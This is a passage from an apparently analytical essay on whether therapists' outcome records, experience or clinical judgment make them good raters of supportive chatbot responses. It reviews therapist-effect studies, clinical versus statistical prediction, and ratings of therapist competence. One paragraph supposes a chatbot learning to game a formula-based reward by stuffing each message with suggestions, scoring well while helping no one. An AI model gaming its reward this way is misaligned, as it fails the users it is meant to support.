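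Even 1.5% may be too high. Clients had skipped 29% of the questionnaires, and Feliciano and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Without those estimates, therapists no longer differed significantly in how much their clients' anxiety fell, and the model for depression could not detect any difference between therapists.

Two other large studies of face-to-face therapy also found small effects. Janse, Geurtzen and colleagues (2024), *Disentangling the Therapist Effect*, studied a Dutch brief-therapy service, and Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, studied an American university's counselling centre.

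| Study | Treatment | Therapists | Clients | Therapist effect on symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkham and colleagues | CBT or counselling, whole service | 110 | 6,258 | 6.2% |
| Saxon and colleagues | CBT or counselling | 61 | 4,034 | 5.8% |
| Mehta and colleagues | CBT or psychodynamic therapy, trial | 59 | 254 | 3–8% |
| Janse and colleagues | Brief mixed therapy | 68 | 5,582 | 2.1% |
| Feliciano and colleagues | Online CBT with a therapist's support | 44 | 8,145 | 1.4–1.5% |
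| Goldberg and colleagues | University counselling | 170 | 6,591 | About 1% |
| Ali and colleagues | Guided self-help and similar | 38 | 1,376 | 0–1.3% |

MindSpot's therapists are among those whose results differ least, which makes it harder to use results to choose chatbot raters from among them. They otherwise seem obvious candidates, because part of their job is to write supportive messages to people they have never met.

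### Finding the better therapists

A therapist effect of 5% describes how much therapists differ but doesn't identify the good ones. To find them, a developer has to average the outcomes of each therapist's clients, and that average is noisy for the same reason a panel's average score is. The reliabilities in the table again come from the Spearman–Brown formula, with clients in place of raters and the therapist effect in place of the single-rater ICC.

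| Therapist effect | Clients on record | Reliability | Chance of ranking two therapists correctly | Gain from choosing the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 0.61 | 79% | 0.24 |
| 5% | 100 | 0.84 | 87% | 0.29 |
| 1.5% | 30 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.10 |
| 1.5% | 100 | 0.60 | 78% | 0.13 |

A coin toss would rank two therapists correctly half the time. The last column shows how much better than average clients would do in future, in standard deviations of client outcome, if the developer hired the fifth of therapists with the best records. Both the ranking column and the last column assume that therapists' true abilities follow a bell curve.

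Measuring a therapist's results with a reliability of 0.8 takes 76 clients if the therapist effect is 5%, and 263 if it is 1.5%. Many therapists have far fewer. The median therapist at Goldberg and colleagues' counselling centre had 19 clients in the data, which gives a reliability of 0.16 if the effect is 1%. Even with larger caseloads, most therapists were statistically indistinguishable from average. This was true of 43 of the 61 therapists in Saxon and colleagues' study, who averaged 66 clients each, and of 85 of the 110 in Barkham and colleagues' service.

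Results from a small number of clients therefore need discounting. Suppose a therapist's 30 clients improved by 3 points more than expected on the PHQ-9. The best estimate of that therapist's real advantage is 3 points multiplied by the reliability, which gives 1.8 points if the therapist effect is 5% and 0.9 points if it is 1.5%. Multilevel models do this discounting automatically. Raj's corrections for people who had rated only a few chatbot responses followed the same logic.

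Screening out the weakest therapists may be more practical than finding the best. *Transforming the effectiveness and equity of a psychological therapy service* (James, Saxon and Barkham, 2024) cites an earlier analysis in which 19 therapists had consistently poor results. Removing them would have raised the recovery rate from 61.6% to 64.9%. This is a useful gain for a health service, though again the calculation used the same records that had identified the 19.

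The developer also has to decide what counts as a good result. Janse and colleagues compared 68 therapists on symptom change, dropout, referral elsewhere, number of sessions and client satisfaction. The largest correlation between therapists' averages on any two of these outcomes was 0.32 in absolute value, and some were close to zero, so therapists with unusually satisfied clients were not reliably the ones whose clients' symptoms improved most. Noise in the records weakens such correlations, so the true ones are probably stronger. Even so, a panel of raters chosen for low dropout among their clients could be quite different from one chosen for symptom relief.

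A therapist's results can also depend on which therapy they deliver. *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy* (Coyne, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) pooled five depression trials in which 30 therapists each delivered both CBT and psychodynamic therapy. The two therapies did equally well on average, but 14 of the therapists (47%) were predicted to get better results with one of them, by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a small difference. For 11 of those 14, the better therapy was CBT. The largest predicted difference was 0.65 standard deviations.

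Each therapist treated only about eight of the 492 clients in each therapy, so Coyne and colleagues have much stronger evidence that therapists vary in this way than they have about any particular therapist. The trials also assigned clients to treatments at random but apparently not to therapists, so some therapists may have had easier clients in one therapy than in the other. If the result holds up, a therapist's record with CBT clients is weaker evidence than it seems of their skill at open-ended emotional support, which is what many chatbot users want. Asking therapists about their strengths is a poor substitute, since Coyne and colleagues cite research in which therapists misjudged which problems they treated best.

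### Years of experience

A developer who can't get outcome records will probably choose experts by seniority instead. Most studies of seniority compare senior and junior therapists at one point in time, but those groups also differ in age, training and the clients they see. Goldberg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each therapist's later clients with their earlier ones. Their data covered 6,591 clients and 170 therapists, a few of whom had worked at the centre for almost 18 years.

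The therapists got very slightly worse. The average client improved by 0.94 standard deviations, and this figure fell by 0.012 for each year of a therapist's experience, which would amount to 0.12 over a decade. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that one fewer client in 148 would have a successful outcome each year.

The decline is unlikely to reflect more experienced therapists getting harder cases, because the centre assigned clients mostly by who had a free slot. It also remained when Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for clients' initial distress, length of treatment, therapists' age, caseload and early dropout, and when they left out therapists with less than a year of data. The decline is too small to matter much in practice. The more important result is that outcomes did not improve with experience, even though therapists could see their clients' scores before every session.

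Goldberg and colleagues also report that 39% of therapists improved over time. This is the share whose individual trend line sloped upwards. With a median of 19 clients per therapist, many lines would slope upwards by chance even if every therapist were getting slightly worse at the same rate, so the figure isn't a count of therapists who were learning. In the full model, therapists' trends did differ by more than chance, but the differences explained almost none of the variance in client outcomes.

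Experience did seem to help therapists keep clients. The odds that a client would leave after one or two sessions fell by about 2% for each year the therapist had been there.

The study is limited because half the therapists had less than 2.6 years of data. Some had practised for years before they joined, and Goldberg and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed the trend, but the study still covers only a few years of most careers. It also took place at a single clinic that treated students.

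Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the analysis at a German university's outpatient clinic, with 241 therapists and 3,432 clients. They found largely no link between experience and outcome, whether they measured experience in days or in clients treated, and whether the outcome was change in symptoms, remission or early dropout. They also found preliminary signs that experienced therapists got the same results in fewer sessions, which would be a benefit that comparing final scores would miss.

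Guided internet treatment shows much the same pattern. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention* examined how clients' improvement changed for every 100 clients a therapist had already treated. In one trial, improvement on the PHQ-9 fell by a negligible 0.05 points. In another, it fell by 0.58 points (confidence interval 0.13 to 1.03).

Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1995 meta-analysis by Stein and Lambert in which therapists with more training and experience had modestly better outcomes and fewer dropouts, though more recent comparisons have mostly failed to find better outcomes. They also describe a study of 23 trainees who got better at using helping skills and building a working relationship with clients during their training, but whose clients' symptoms improved no more than before. A clinician could likewise get better at recognising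 a well-made response without getting better at predicting how it will affect the person who receives it.

### Feedback and deliberate practice

Experience may fail to improve results because therapists get poor feedback. They see whether a client is improving, but not what would have happened if they had said something else, and a client who stops coming may have recovered or given up. Raters of chatbot responses usually get no feedback at all.

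Some services have tried to supply the missing feedback. James and colleagues describe the Calgary Counselling Centre in Canada, where Goldberg and a different group of co-authors followed 153 therapists over seven years. The centre combined regular feedback on outcomes with deliberate practice, in which therapists work repeatedly on a specific weakness with someone to correct them. Clients' outcomes improved by an average of 0.035 standard deviations a year (d = 0.035), or about a quarter of a standard deviation over the seven years. The improvement did not come from hiring better therapists.

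Outcomes at the university centre fell by 0.012 a year, and the contrast with Calgary suggests that feedback or practice may help. But the Calgary study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of feedback and practice from each other or from other changes in an organisation that has decided to improve.

James and colleagues' own study followed a failing English service through three 18-month periods. The first was the baseline. In the second, managers introduced weekly supervision focused on clients' recovery. In the third, therapists joined monthly peer groups to practise small skills that they and their supervisors had chosen. Among the 35 therapists who were there throughout, the share of clients with a reliable improvement in depression rose from just under 50% to 55% and then 56%. The therapist effect fell from 4.9% to 4.7% and then 1.8%.

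It looks as if supervision raised the average and practice made the therapists' results more alike, although average change on the PHQ-9 did not differ significantly between the periods. This study also had no control group, and a service inspected because its results are poor may well improve afterwards anyway. If the therapists' results did become more alike, selecting therapists by their record would be less reliable, because a ranking from the first period would have been a weaker guide to who got the best results in the third.

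Research on individual therapists' practice habits is weaker. Chow, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *The role of deliberate practice*, found that therapists who spent more time trying to improve their skills had better client outcomes, whereas years of experience, profession and highest qualification did not predict outcomes. Only 17 therapists took part in that analysis. FORRT's *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists*, a replication catalogue entry, records one attempt to repeat the result, which failed in 2022, so a developer who asked candidates how many hours they spend on practice would be relying on a finding that did not replicate.

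Supervisors seem a more natural choice, because they already do something like rating when they watch or hear about another person's work and say what was good and bad about it. Miller, Hubbard and Chow (2018) describe a five-year study of 23 supervisors, 175 therapists and 6,521 clients. Client outcomes did not differ significantly by supervisor, and the supervisors' experience, profession and qualifications did not predict them either.

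This study comes closer to the rater's task than studies of therapists treating their own clients, but it still measures that task only indirectly, because a supervisor can judge a session correctly and fail to change what the therapist does next. With only 23 supervisors, the study could also have missed a small difference between them.

### Professionals and trained non-specialists

The other common way to choose raters is by professional qualification, and OpenAI's pool consists entirely of physicians and psychologists. Strupp and Hadley's 1979 study, the best-known early test of what such qualifications add to treatment, compared experienced therapists with college professors. The professors had no training in therapy, but the researchers chose them for their ability to form understanding relationships. The clients, male students with problems such as anxiety and depression, improved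 on average as much with the professors as with the therapists.

The study was small, and it covered only fairly well-functioning young men. The professors had in effect been selected for interpersonal skill, so they don't represent untrained people in general. Tests of that skill, covered in a later section, suggest that it is a better basis for selection than a degree.

By the mid-1980s there were enough studies comparing professionals with paraprofessionals (helpers without a full professional qualification) to pool the findings. One review had concluded that paraprofessionals got better results. Berman and Norton re-examined the evidence in 1985, excluded the studies with serious flaws, and found the two groups about equally effective overall. They also found hints that professionals did better in short treatments and with older clients.

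Research on therapists in training is similarly inconclusive. *Differences among trainees in client outcomes associated with the phase model* cites reviews that found a lack of evidence that training improves results. It also criticizes much of the research for covering few cases and only short-term outcomes. Discussions of this literature often confuse the absence of good evidence that training helps with good evidence that it makes no difference, which would be a stronger finding.

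Recent randomised trials provide more convincing evidence, though on a narrower question. Singla and colleagues reported a trial in 2025 of more than 1,200 pregnant women and new mothers with symptoms of depression. Specialists such as psychologists and psychiatrists treated half of them, and nurses, midwives and doulas trained by the researchers treated the rest. Everyone received behavioural activation, a short, structured therapy that helps people return to activities they value. This was a non-inferiority trial, and it found that the non-specialists' results were not worse than the specialists' by more than a margin fixed in advance.

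Trials like this one show that people without a mental health qualification can deliver a specific treatment to a specific group about as well as specialists can. They don't show that expertise is unnecessary, because specialists developed the therapy, wrote the manual, and taught and supervised the non-specialists, so both arms of the trial relied heavily on professional judgment. These trials also didn't test whether a nurse or a doula could have devised the treatment. Similarly, even if non-clinicians can apply detailed scoring rules like VERA-MH's, someone still has to write those rules.

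They also provide little evidence about emergencies, because trials of brief outpatient therapy generally refer people in immediate danger elsewhere. A developer who needs raters for conversations about psychosis or suicide can't assume the same equality applies to those conversations.

### Treating people and judging text

All of this evidence concerns people treating clients. A rater does something else, and the two jobs may call on different abilities.

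Therapists' results seem to differ partly because of things that a single written response doesn't contain. In Saxon and colleagues' data, clients who dropped out improved by about six points less on the PHQ-9 than those who finished, after adjustment. Saxon and colleagues also cite evidence that therapists differ in how well they notice and repair a strained relationship with a client. If the person who has stopped answering their friends' calls also misses two appointments, one therapist might ring them, say the right thing in the right tone, and get them back. That would improve the therapist's record, but choosing between a question about the phone and a suggestion to text a friend requires none of those skills.

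The reverse is also possible. A therapist may know what a good reply would be but fail to produce it with an upset person in the room and little time to think. Comparing two finished responses at a desk removes that difficulty. Many people can competently judge work that they perform poorly themselves, and some gifted performers can't explain or recognise what they do.

The usual argument for having senior clinicians supply preference labels is that experience improves therapists' results, and that therapists with better results have better judgment. Goldberg and colleagues and Germer and colleagues found no support for the first step. A developer who pays more for twenty years of practice, on the assumption that those years produced a better therapist, is probably paying for an improvement that didn't happen. Senior clinicians could still judge text better than junior ones for some other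 reason, for instance because they may have seen more of the rare cases in which an ordinary-looking message was a sign of danger. The next section covers the separate research on whether experience makes clinical judgments more accurate.

*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* found no significant correlation between 29 therapists' years of CBT experience and their competence in standardised role-plays. The estimated correlation was −0.33, so if anything the more experienced therapists did worse. Experience had no significant effect on clients' outcomes either.

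The evidence for choosing raters by their outcome records is better than the evidence for choosing them by seniority, but both methods are less useful if skill at treating people doesn't carry over to judging text. Suppose a developer hires the top fifth of therapists based on records of 30 clients each. If the therapist effect is 5%, this group would be about 1.1 standard deviations better than the average therapist at treating people. If the two skills correlate at 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, the group would be about 0.33 standard deviations better than average at judging text. With a therapist effect of 1.5%, their advantage at judging text would be about 0.24 standard deviations. None of these studies measured the correlation, and if it is close to zero, the records don't help in choosing raters, however many clients they cover.

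## Clinicians' predictions compared with statistical formulas

When a clinician prefers one supportive response to another, they are partly predicting that the person will do better after reading it. The labelling studies described so far did not check such predictions against what happened next. But psychologists have tested clinicians' predictions about people for almost a century, usually by comparing them with those of a simple formula.

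### Meehl's question

The American psychologist Paul Meehl posed the question in its best-known form in 1954. If a clinician and a formula have the same information about someone, such as test scores, a life history and interview notes, which prediction is more often right? The clinician weighs the information in their head, while the formula combines it by a rule that always gives the same answer for the same facts. Meehl was asking only about how to combine information, so the formula may use observations that only a clinician could make.

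*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) dates the first comparison to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. His formula counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in the offender's favour according to expert opinion. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the formula at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

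A 1941 study by Wittman is closer to rating AI responses, because many of the formula's inputs were impressionistic. The formula combined 30 ratings of patients with schizophrenia to predict how they would respond to electroshock therapy. Some ratings were fairly factual, such as how long the illness had lasted, and others were highly interpretive judgments of character. Wittman chose the weights by judgment, drawing on earlier research. Across 343 patients, the formula's predictions were right about 81% of the time, compared with about 45% for psychiatrists who made an overall forecast at a case conference. The hospital's therapy staff also judged the outcomes, which probably inflated the psychiatrists' measured accuracy.

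### How large the gap is

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that statistical formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47% of studies, and clinicians in 6 to 16%.

Grove and Meehl compared the two methods across the same 136 studies, and counted a study for one side only if the gap was at least as large as that between a 50% and a 60% hit rate. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. The clinicians usually had all the information that the formula used, and more. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl could not identify a kind of prediction at which clinicians excel.

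Grove and Meehl argue that when clinicians and formulas predict equally well, the tie should count in favour of formulas because they are cheaper. That makes sense for parole boards, which already have records of who reoffended. It is less convincing for supportive AI, where a developer would first have to pay to find out how users fared. If clinicians predict as well as formulas in about half of the studies, clinical judgment is a reasonable stopgap until data on users' outcomes exist.

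Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 67 studies in 2006. According to a summary by Palo Alto University, formulas were 13% more accurate than clinicians overall and 17% more accurate at predicting violent or criminal behaviour. The 13% figure comes from the most rigorous comparisons, which supplied 48 of the 92 effect sizes. The gap also varied with the setting, the type of formula and how much information the clinicians and formulas each had.

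Grove and colleagues found that formulas kept their advantage across tasks, judges and kinds of data, but clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. This is a bad sign for labelling, because conversations with a chatbot are also vivid, personal and easy to build a story around. Formulas with fitted weights did better than simple sums. Letting one factor change the effect of another added only about two percentage points to the formulas' advantage in hit rate, once Grove and Meehl left out one very large study.

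More recent work on offending has found similar results. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues pooled 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*. Structured tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgment did.

In medical diagnosis, the comparison is less one-sided. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between rules and doctors mostly to their different thresholds for calling a case positive. A doctor who would rather raise ten false alarms than miss one illness will look inaccurate by some measures and sensible by others. So will a rater who rejects any response with even a small chance of encouraging self-harm.

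### Consistency and the right weights

Clinicians can lose to a formula because they weight the facts wrongly or because they weight them differently from one day to the next. Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, separate these problems with an equation from research on judgment:

accuracy = matching × predictability × consistency

Accuracy is the correlation between the clinician's judgments and the outcome. Predictability is how well the best weighted formula could predict that outcome from the available facts. Matching is how closely the clinician's typical weighting agrees with the best one, and consistency is how reliably the clinician applies their typical weighting. The equation holds if the part of the judgments that the clinician's weights don't explain is unrelated to the part of the outcomes that the best weights don't explain.

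With invented values of 0.5 for predictability, 0.6 for matching and 0.7 for consistency, the clinician's accuracy is 0.21. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.30, and adding the best weights would raise it to 0.50.

In a 1970 study described in Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologist Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, without using the correct diagnoses, and tested it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, which showed the value of consistency. A meta-analysis by Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann also found that replacing judges with models of themselves tends to work.

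A reward model trained on one clinician's labels is this kind of imitation. It learns the stable pattern in the clinician's choices and loses some of the random variation, so it might predict outcomes better than the clinician. In the example, it could raise accuracy from 0.21 to 0.30. Reaching 0.50 requires better weights, which preference labels can't supply because they contain no information about outcomes.

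### Clients who get worse

Clinicians seem particularly bad at predicting when treatment will fail. *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback* (de Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz, 2022) describes a 2005 study by Hannan, Lambert and colleagues in which therapists predicted that 3 of 550 clients would be worse off at the end of treatment. In fact, 40 were, so the therapists missed at least 37 of them.

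Someone who predicted that no client would get worse would have been right about 510 of the 550 clients, or 93%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a rater can spot harm, for the same reason that percentage agreement is a poor measure of reliability when nearly every response passes.

Hannan and colleagues' alternative was a questionnaire that clients filled in regularly, with rules for comparing each client's scores with the expected progress. In *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005), they report that such methods identified every client who had deteriorated by the end of therapy, and 85% of them by the third session. These figures leave out false alarms. If the rules had also flagged a fifth of the clients who did not get worse, there would have been 102 false alarms alongside the 40 correct ones. The rules might still be worth using, since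 a false alarm leads to little more than a closer look at the client.

The rules also used reports from clients already in treatment, an advantage that a rater lacks. The rules' results are therefore better evidence for following up with users than for any particular way of judging a response in advance.

### Predicting who would stop self-harming

The best recent comparison, *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (Pontén, Flygare and colleagues, 2024), is less favourable to formulas. It studied Swedish adolescents aged 13 to 17 who injured themselves without wanting to die and were due to have a 12-week online therapy that teaches people to manage their emotions. After meeting each patient, one of 15 psychologists or psychotherapists predicted whether the patient would be free of self-injury in the month after treatment. Pontén and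 colleagues asked the clinicians to rely on their "clinical hunch".

They then trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on 44 facts that had been available to the clinicians.

| | Clinicians | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 63% | 67% |
| Correct among patients who stopped | 74% | 61% |
| Correct among patients who did not stop | 52% | 72% |

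The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Both did better than a rule predicting that everyone would stop, which was right 49% of the time. With about 130 patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points. The finished model was also not tested on a separate group of patients, so we don't know how close to 67% its accuracy would be elsewhere.

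The clinicians were again more optimistic. They identified most of the patients who stopped but only about half of those who did not. They also predicted that 98% of patients would show some general improvement, so there were too few predictions of any other outcome for Pontén and colleagues to analyse.

Adding the clinicians' predictions to the model did not make it more accurate, so what they learned from meeting patients in person did not seem to add anything useful to the questionnaires and background facts. The model's most important predictor was how much trouble patients said they had managing their emotions. Patients who reported more trouble were more likely to stop, perhaps because the therapy suited them or because extreme scores tend to drift back towards normal.

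Clinicians' more confident predictions were not significantly more likely to be right, and clinicians did not get more accurate as they saw more patients. The second finding is weak evidence about the effect of practice, because each clinician saw only about nine patients on average and had to wait about four months, or longer for patients who started later, to learn whether a prediction had come true.

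### Experience and confidence

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) provides much more evidence on experience, pooling research on 4,607 clinicians. More experienced or better-educated clinicians judged more accurately, but only by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time. A later analysis of research from 1997 to 2010 gave a similar figure, 0.16.

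These averages mostly compare clinicians with other clinicians, so they don't show that a lay rater would do equally well. One of the largest differences in the 2009 analysis, 1.71 standard deviations, came from a study comparing people with no clinical experience to people with a lot. Some training may help considerably even if twenty more years of experience add little. This fits the earlier evidence that trained coders notice things that crowdworkers miss.

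A developer would also learn little about clinicians' accuracy by asking how sure they are. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy across 36 studies and 1,485 clinicians. Confidence explains only about 2% of the variance in accuracy, although Miller and colleagues point out that the link is stronger than earlier researchers had assumed.

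Two of the conditions that affected the link between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy apply to labelling. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy when clinicians worked from written materials, as raters of chatbot responses do, but a worse guide when they made repeated judgments, and a rater may label hundreds of pairs. A developer could easily record raters' confidence, but would need some outcomes to find out whether it predicted accuracy.

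### Why experience may teach so little

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They agreed that intuition is trustworthy only when the situation contains reliable signs of what will happen and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

A fire commander can learn to predict when a building will collapse, because there are warning signs and the commander soon finds out which ones mattered. Psychotherapists get good feedback on some short-term tasks, but feedback on their long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. It also encourages overconfidence, because people who are good at one task can't easily tell where that skill ends.

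For preference labels, this suggests that clinicians may be much better at predicting how someone will reply to a message than how they will be doing a month later. A therapist sees many times a day whether a question makes a client open up or shut down. If the person who has stopped answering their friends' calls is asked what goes through their mind, an experienced therapist may well know how they will reply. But the therapist can't see whether suggesting that they text a friend would have done more to end the isolation.

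Even a therapist who kept careful records would struggle to learn which of two habits of responding helps clients more. Suppose one improves outcomes by 0.1 standard deviations compared with the other, a size chosen only for illustration. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 1,570 clients in each group. The median therapist in Goldberg and colleagues' study of therapist experience had 19 clients in total.

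People still form opinions when the evidence is this thin. Ruscio's *The Clinician as Subject* describes experiments in which psychologists and laypeople both believed that suspicious people draw figures with large eyes. When shown drawings in which the opposite was true, people still reported seeing the link they expected. Similarly, a therapist who believes in open questions can remember the clients who were asked one and recovered, but forget those who recovered without one.

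*Expertise in Psychotherapy* (Tracey, Wampold and colleagues, 2014) goes further and argues that the profession has not shown that skill grows with experience. It attributes this to poor information about outcomes and to therapists' unreliable reasoning about the information they do get. Feedback on outcomes is associated with better results for clients, but the paper found no evidence that it makes therapists more skilled. *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy* (Tracey, Wampold and colleagues, 2015) therefore calls feedback necessary but not sufficient, and recommends that therapists make specific predictions and look for evidence against them.

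In their 2015 article, Tracey and colleagues also reject a proposal by the psychologists Shanteau and Weiss to judge therapists by how well they follow the accepted standards of their profession, and insist on judging them by outcomes. Shanteau and Weiss themselves had given the example of an astrologer, who can be an expert in the rules of astrology and still predict nothing. Similarly, a panel can agree on whether a response follows a checklist without being able to predict whether the response will help.

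Defenders of therapists' expertise have two main replies. Hill, Spiegel and colleagues (2017), in *Therapist Expertise in Psychotherapy Revisited*, object that much of the argument against therapists rests on how accurately they judge cases, not how well they do therapy. They compare therapy to improvisation and would assess it mainly by a therapist's performance, way of thinking and client outcomes. Rønnestad (2016), in *Is Expertise in Psychotherapy a Useful Construct?*, argues that tests of expertise built on stable, repeated tasks don't suit a therapeutic relationship, which changes from moment to moment. He cites a study of experienced, highly regarded therapists whose clients had improved by 1.45 standard deviations three to four years after therapy. He reports no comparison with less experienced therapists, so the result can't show that experience was responsible.

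Both replies may defend therapists well, but they weaken the case for using therapists as raters because they draw a sharper distinction between treating people and judging text. Labelling involves judging a case, so it resembles the tasks studied in the research that Hill and colleagues want to set aside.

More accurate judgments would not necessarily lead to better therapy. Tracey and colleagues note that nobody had yet shown that therapists who judge cases more accurately get better results, though it seems natural to assume they do.

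### Predicting a person's course and comparing two texts

The research on prediction can't show how well clinicians label responses. Most of it is about predicting how a person will fare, which depends heavily on how ill they are, whether they have support and what else happens to them. A preference label compares two responses to the same person, so these factors are the same for both.

Comparing two responses to the same person could make labelling easier, because a clinician who is too optimistic about every client might still choose the better response. But the strongest predictors in Pontén and colleagues' model were facts about the patients, such as their stress and how often they had injured themselves. These facts can help predict who will recover, but they can't by themselves show which of two messages is better. The labeller has to judge the effect of a few sentences, which is probably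 small compared with everything else in the person's life.

These studies also had recorded outcomes, which developers mostly lack. Not all the formulas used outcomes to set their weights. Burgess gave every factor the same weight, and Wittman chose weights by judgment. When experts have picked sensible factors, applying them consistently can apparently improve predictions a lot. But both researchers still needed outcomes to find out whether their formulas worked.

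According to Kahneman and Klein, a good formula needs the right variables, a reliable measure of success, many similar cases, benefits that justify the cost, and conditions that don't change too quickly. Supportive AI has plenty of similar cases, but the right variables are much less certain, and conditions change with every new model.

Training a chatbot on a formula adds a further difficulty, because the chatbot will produce more of whatever the formula rewards. Prisoners could not change their age or past offences to improve their scores on Burgess's count. If specific suggestions helped people when therapists made them occasionally, a chatbot that learns to put three in every message may score highly without helping anyone.

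### Scoring features and fitting the weights

In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that experts are much better at choosing and recognising relevant information than at combining it. Their judgment is therefore most useful for deciding what to look at and scoring it, and a formula can then combine the scores. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) gives an example from heart disease, in which researchers ask doctors which features of a heart trace they look at, then fit a statistical model that predicts the outcome from those features.

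A developer could apply this to supportive responses. Clinicians would propose the features, and raters would score each feature separately without saying which response they preferred. The developer would then find the weights that best predict what happened to people who received such responses. Ideally, the developer would assign responses at random, because otherwise the weights would partly reflect which people got which responses. A later section covers how to collect those outcomes.

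In this example, raters score three responses to the earlier person who thinks their friends only call out of pity. They score each response from 0 to 4 on three features. All the numbers below are invented.

| Response | Acknowledges feelings | Suggests a specific step | Endorses the user's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "That sounds exhausting", then a question about the phone | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B: Send one friend a short text tonight | 1 | 3 | 0 |
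| C: "You deserve better friends than that" | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose that outcomes from thousands of earlier conversations give weights of 0.2 for acknowledging feelings, 0.3 for suggesting a step and −0.4 for endorsing the user's account. For response B, the predicted improvement on a mood questionnaire, compared with a response that scores zero on every feature, is

0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 − 0.4 × 0 = 1.1 points

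Suppose one clinician values warmth and does not notice endorsement, so their past choices imply weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The table compares both sets of weights with a simple formula that adds the first two features and subtracts the third.

| Response | Weights fitted to outcomes | Clinician's implied weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| C | −0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |

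The clinician would choose C, which appears harmful in the outcome data. The equal weights rank the responses in the same order as the fitted weights, although setting them requires outcome data only to establish whether each feature helps or harms. Dawes showed that such rough formulas often do surprisingly well. The reward in *TherapyGym* is already a formula of this type, with equal weights for nine skills, but its developers decided whether each skill counts for or against a response without using outcomes from real clients.

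Fitted weights are uncertain, and this matters most when responses have similar scores. If the true weight for suggesting a step were 0.1 instead of 0.3, B would score 0.5 and fall just below A, while C would remain far below both. A developer could therefore learn to avoid C long before learning whether A or B is better, which is the question clinicians disagree on.

The method still depends on the people who score the features. If raters often miss a feature, as lay raters did with endorsement, its estimated weight will usually shrink towards zero, and the formula will accept responses that it should reject. Clinicians could also leave out a feature that matters, and the formula would then give it no weight.

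Some decisions should stay outside the formula. Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. We can safely predict that he will go tonight, unless we learn that he has just broken his leg. A sign that a user has a suicide plan is a similar exception. It may be too rare in the outcome data to get a reliable weight, and warmth elsewhere in the response should never make up for ignoring it. A developer could handle such cases with a fixed safety rule or send them to a clinician, and use the fitted weights for ordinary conversations, where a response can look sensible but not help.

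## Whether ratings of a therapist's words predict the client's outcome

Psychotherapy researchers have long used a method very similar to labelling AI responses. A rater listens to a recorded session and scores what the therapist said, and the researchers compare the scores with the client's outcome. These raters judge the therapist's words, whereas the clinicians in the prediction studies judged the client's prospects. If experts can recognise words that help, clients whose therapists score well should get better more often.

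### Expert ratings of adherence and competence

Most of these studies rate adherence, which is how closely the therapist followed the treatment manual, or competence, which is how skilfully they did so. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) pooled 36 studies in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*. The correlation with clients' outcomes was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. One explanation they offered was that the two "play little role in determining symptom change", though they warned that results varied a lot between studies.

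*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated the analysis with 62 studies in which trained or expert raters scored recordings or transcripts. Adherence still did not predict outcomes (correlation 0.06), but competence did (0.17, confidence interval 0.07 to 0.26). If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, then of two clients whose therapists differ in rated competence, the one with the higher-rated therapist does better about 55% of the time.

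Even this small advantage may not come from the words that the experts rated. A highly rated therapist might get good results for another reason, such as persuading clients to keep coming. In seven studies that used multilevel models to allow for differences between therapists, the correlation between competence and outcome was only 0.03. This is discouraging for preference labels, because two responses from one chatbot are more like two sessions with the same therapist than two sessions with different therapists. But the seven studies covered only 517 clients, and their confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so they don't rule out a correlation of 0.17.

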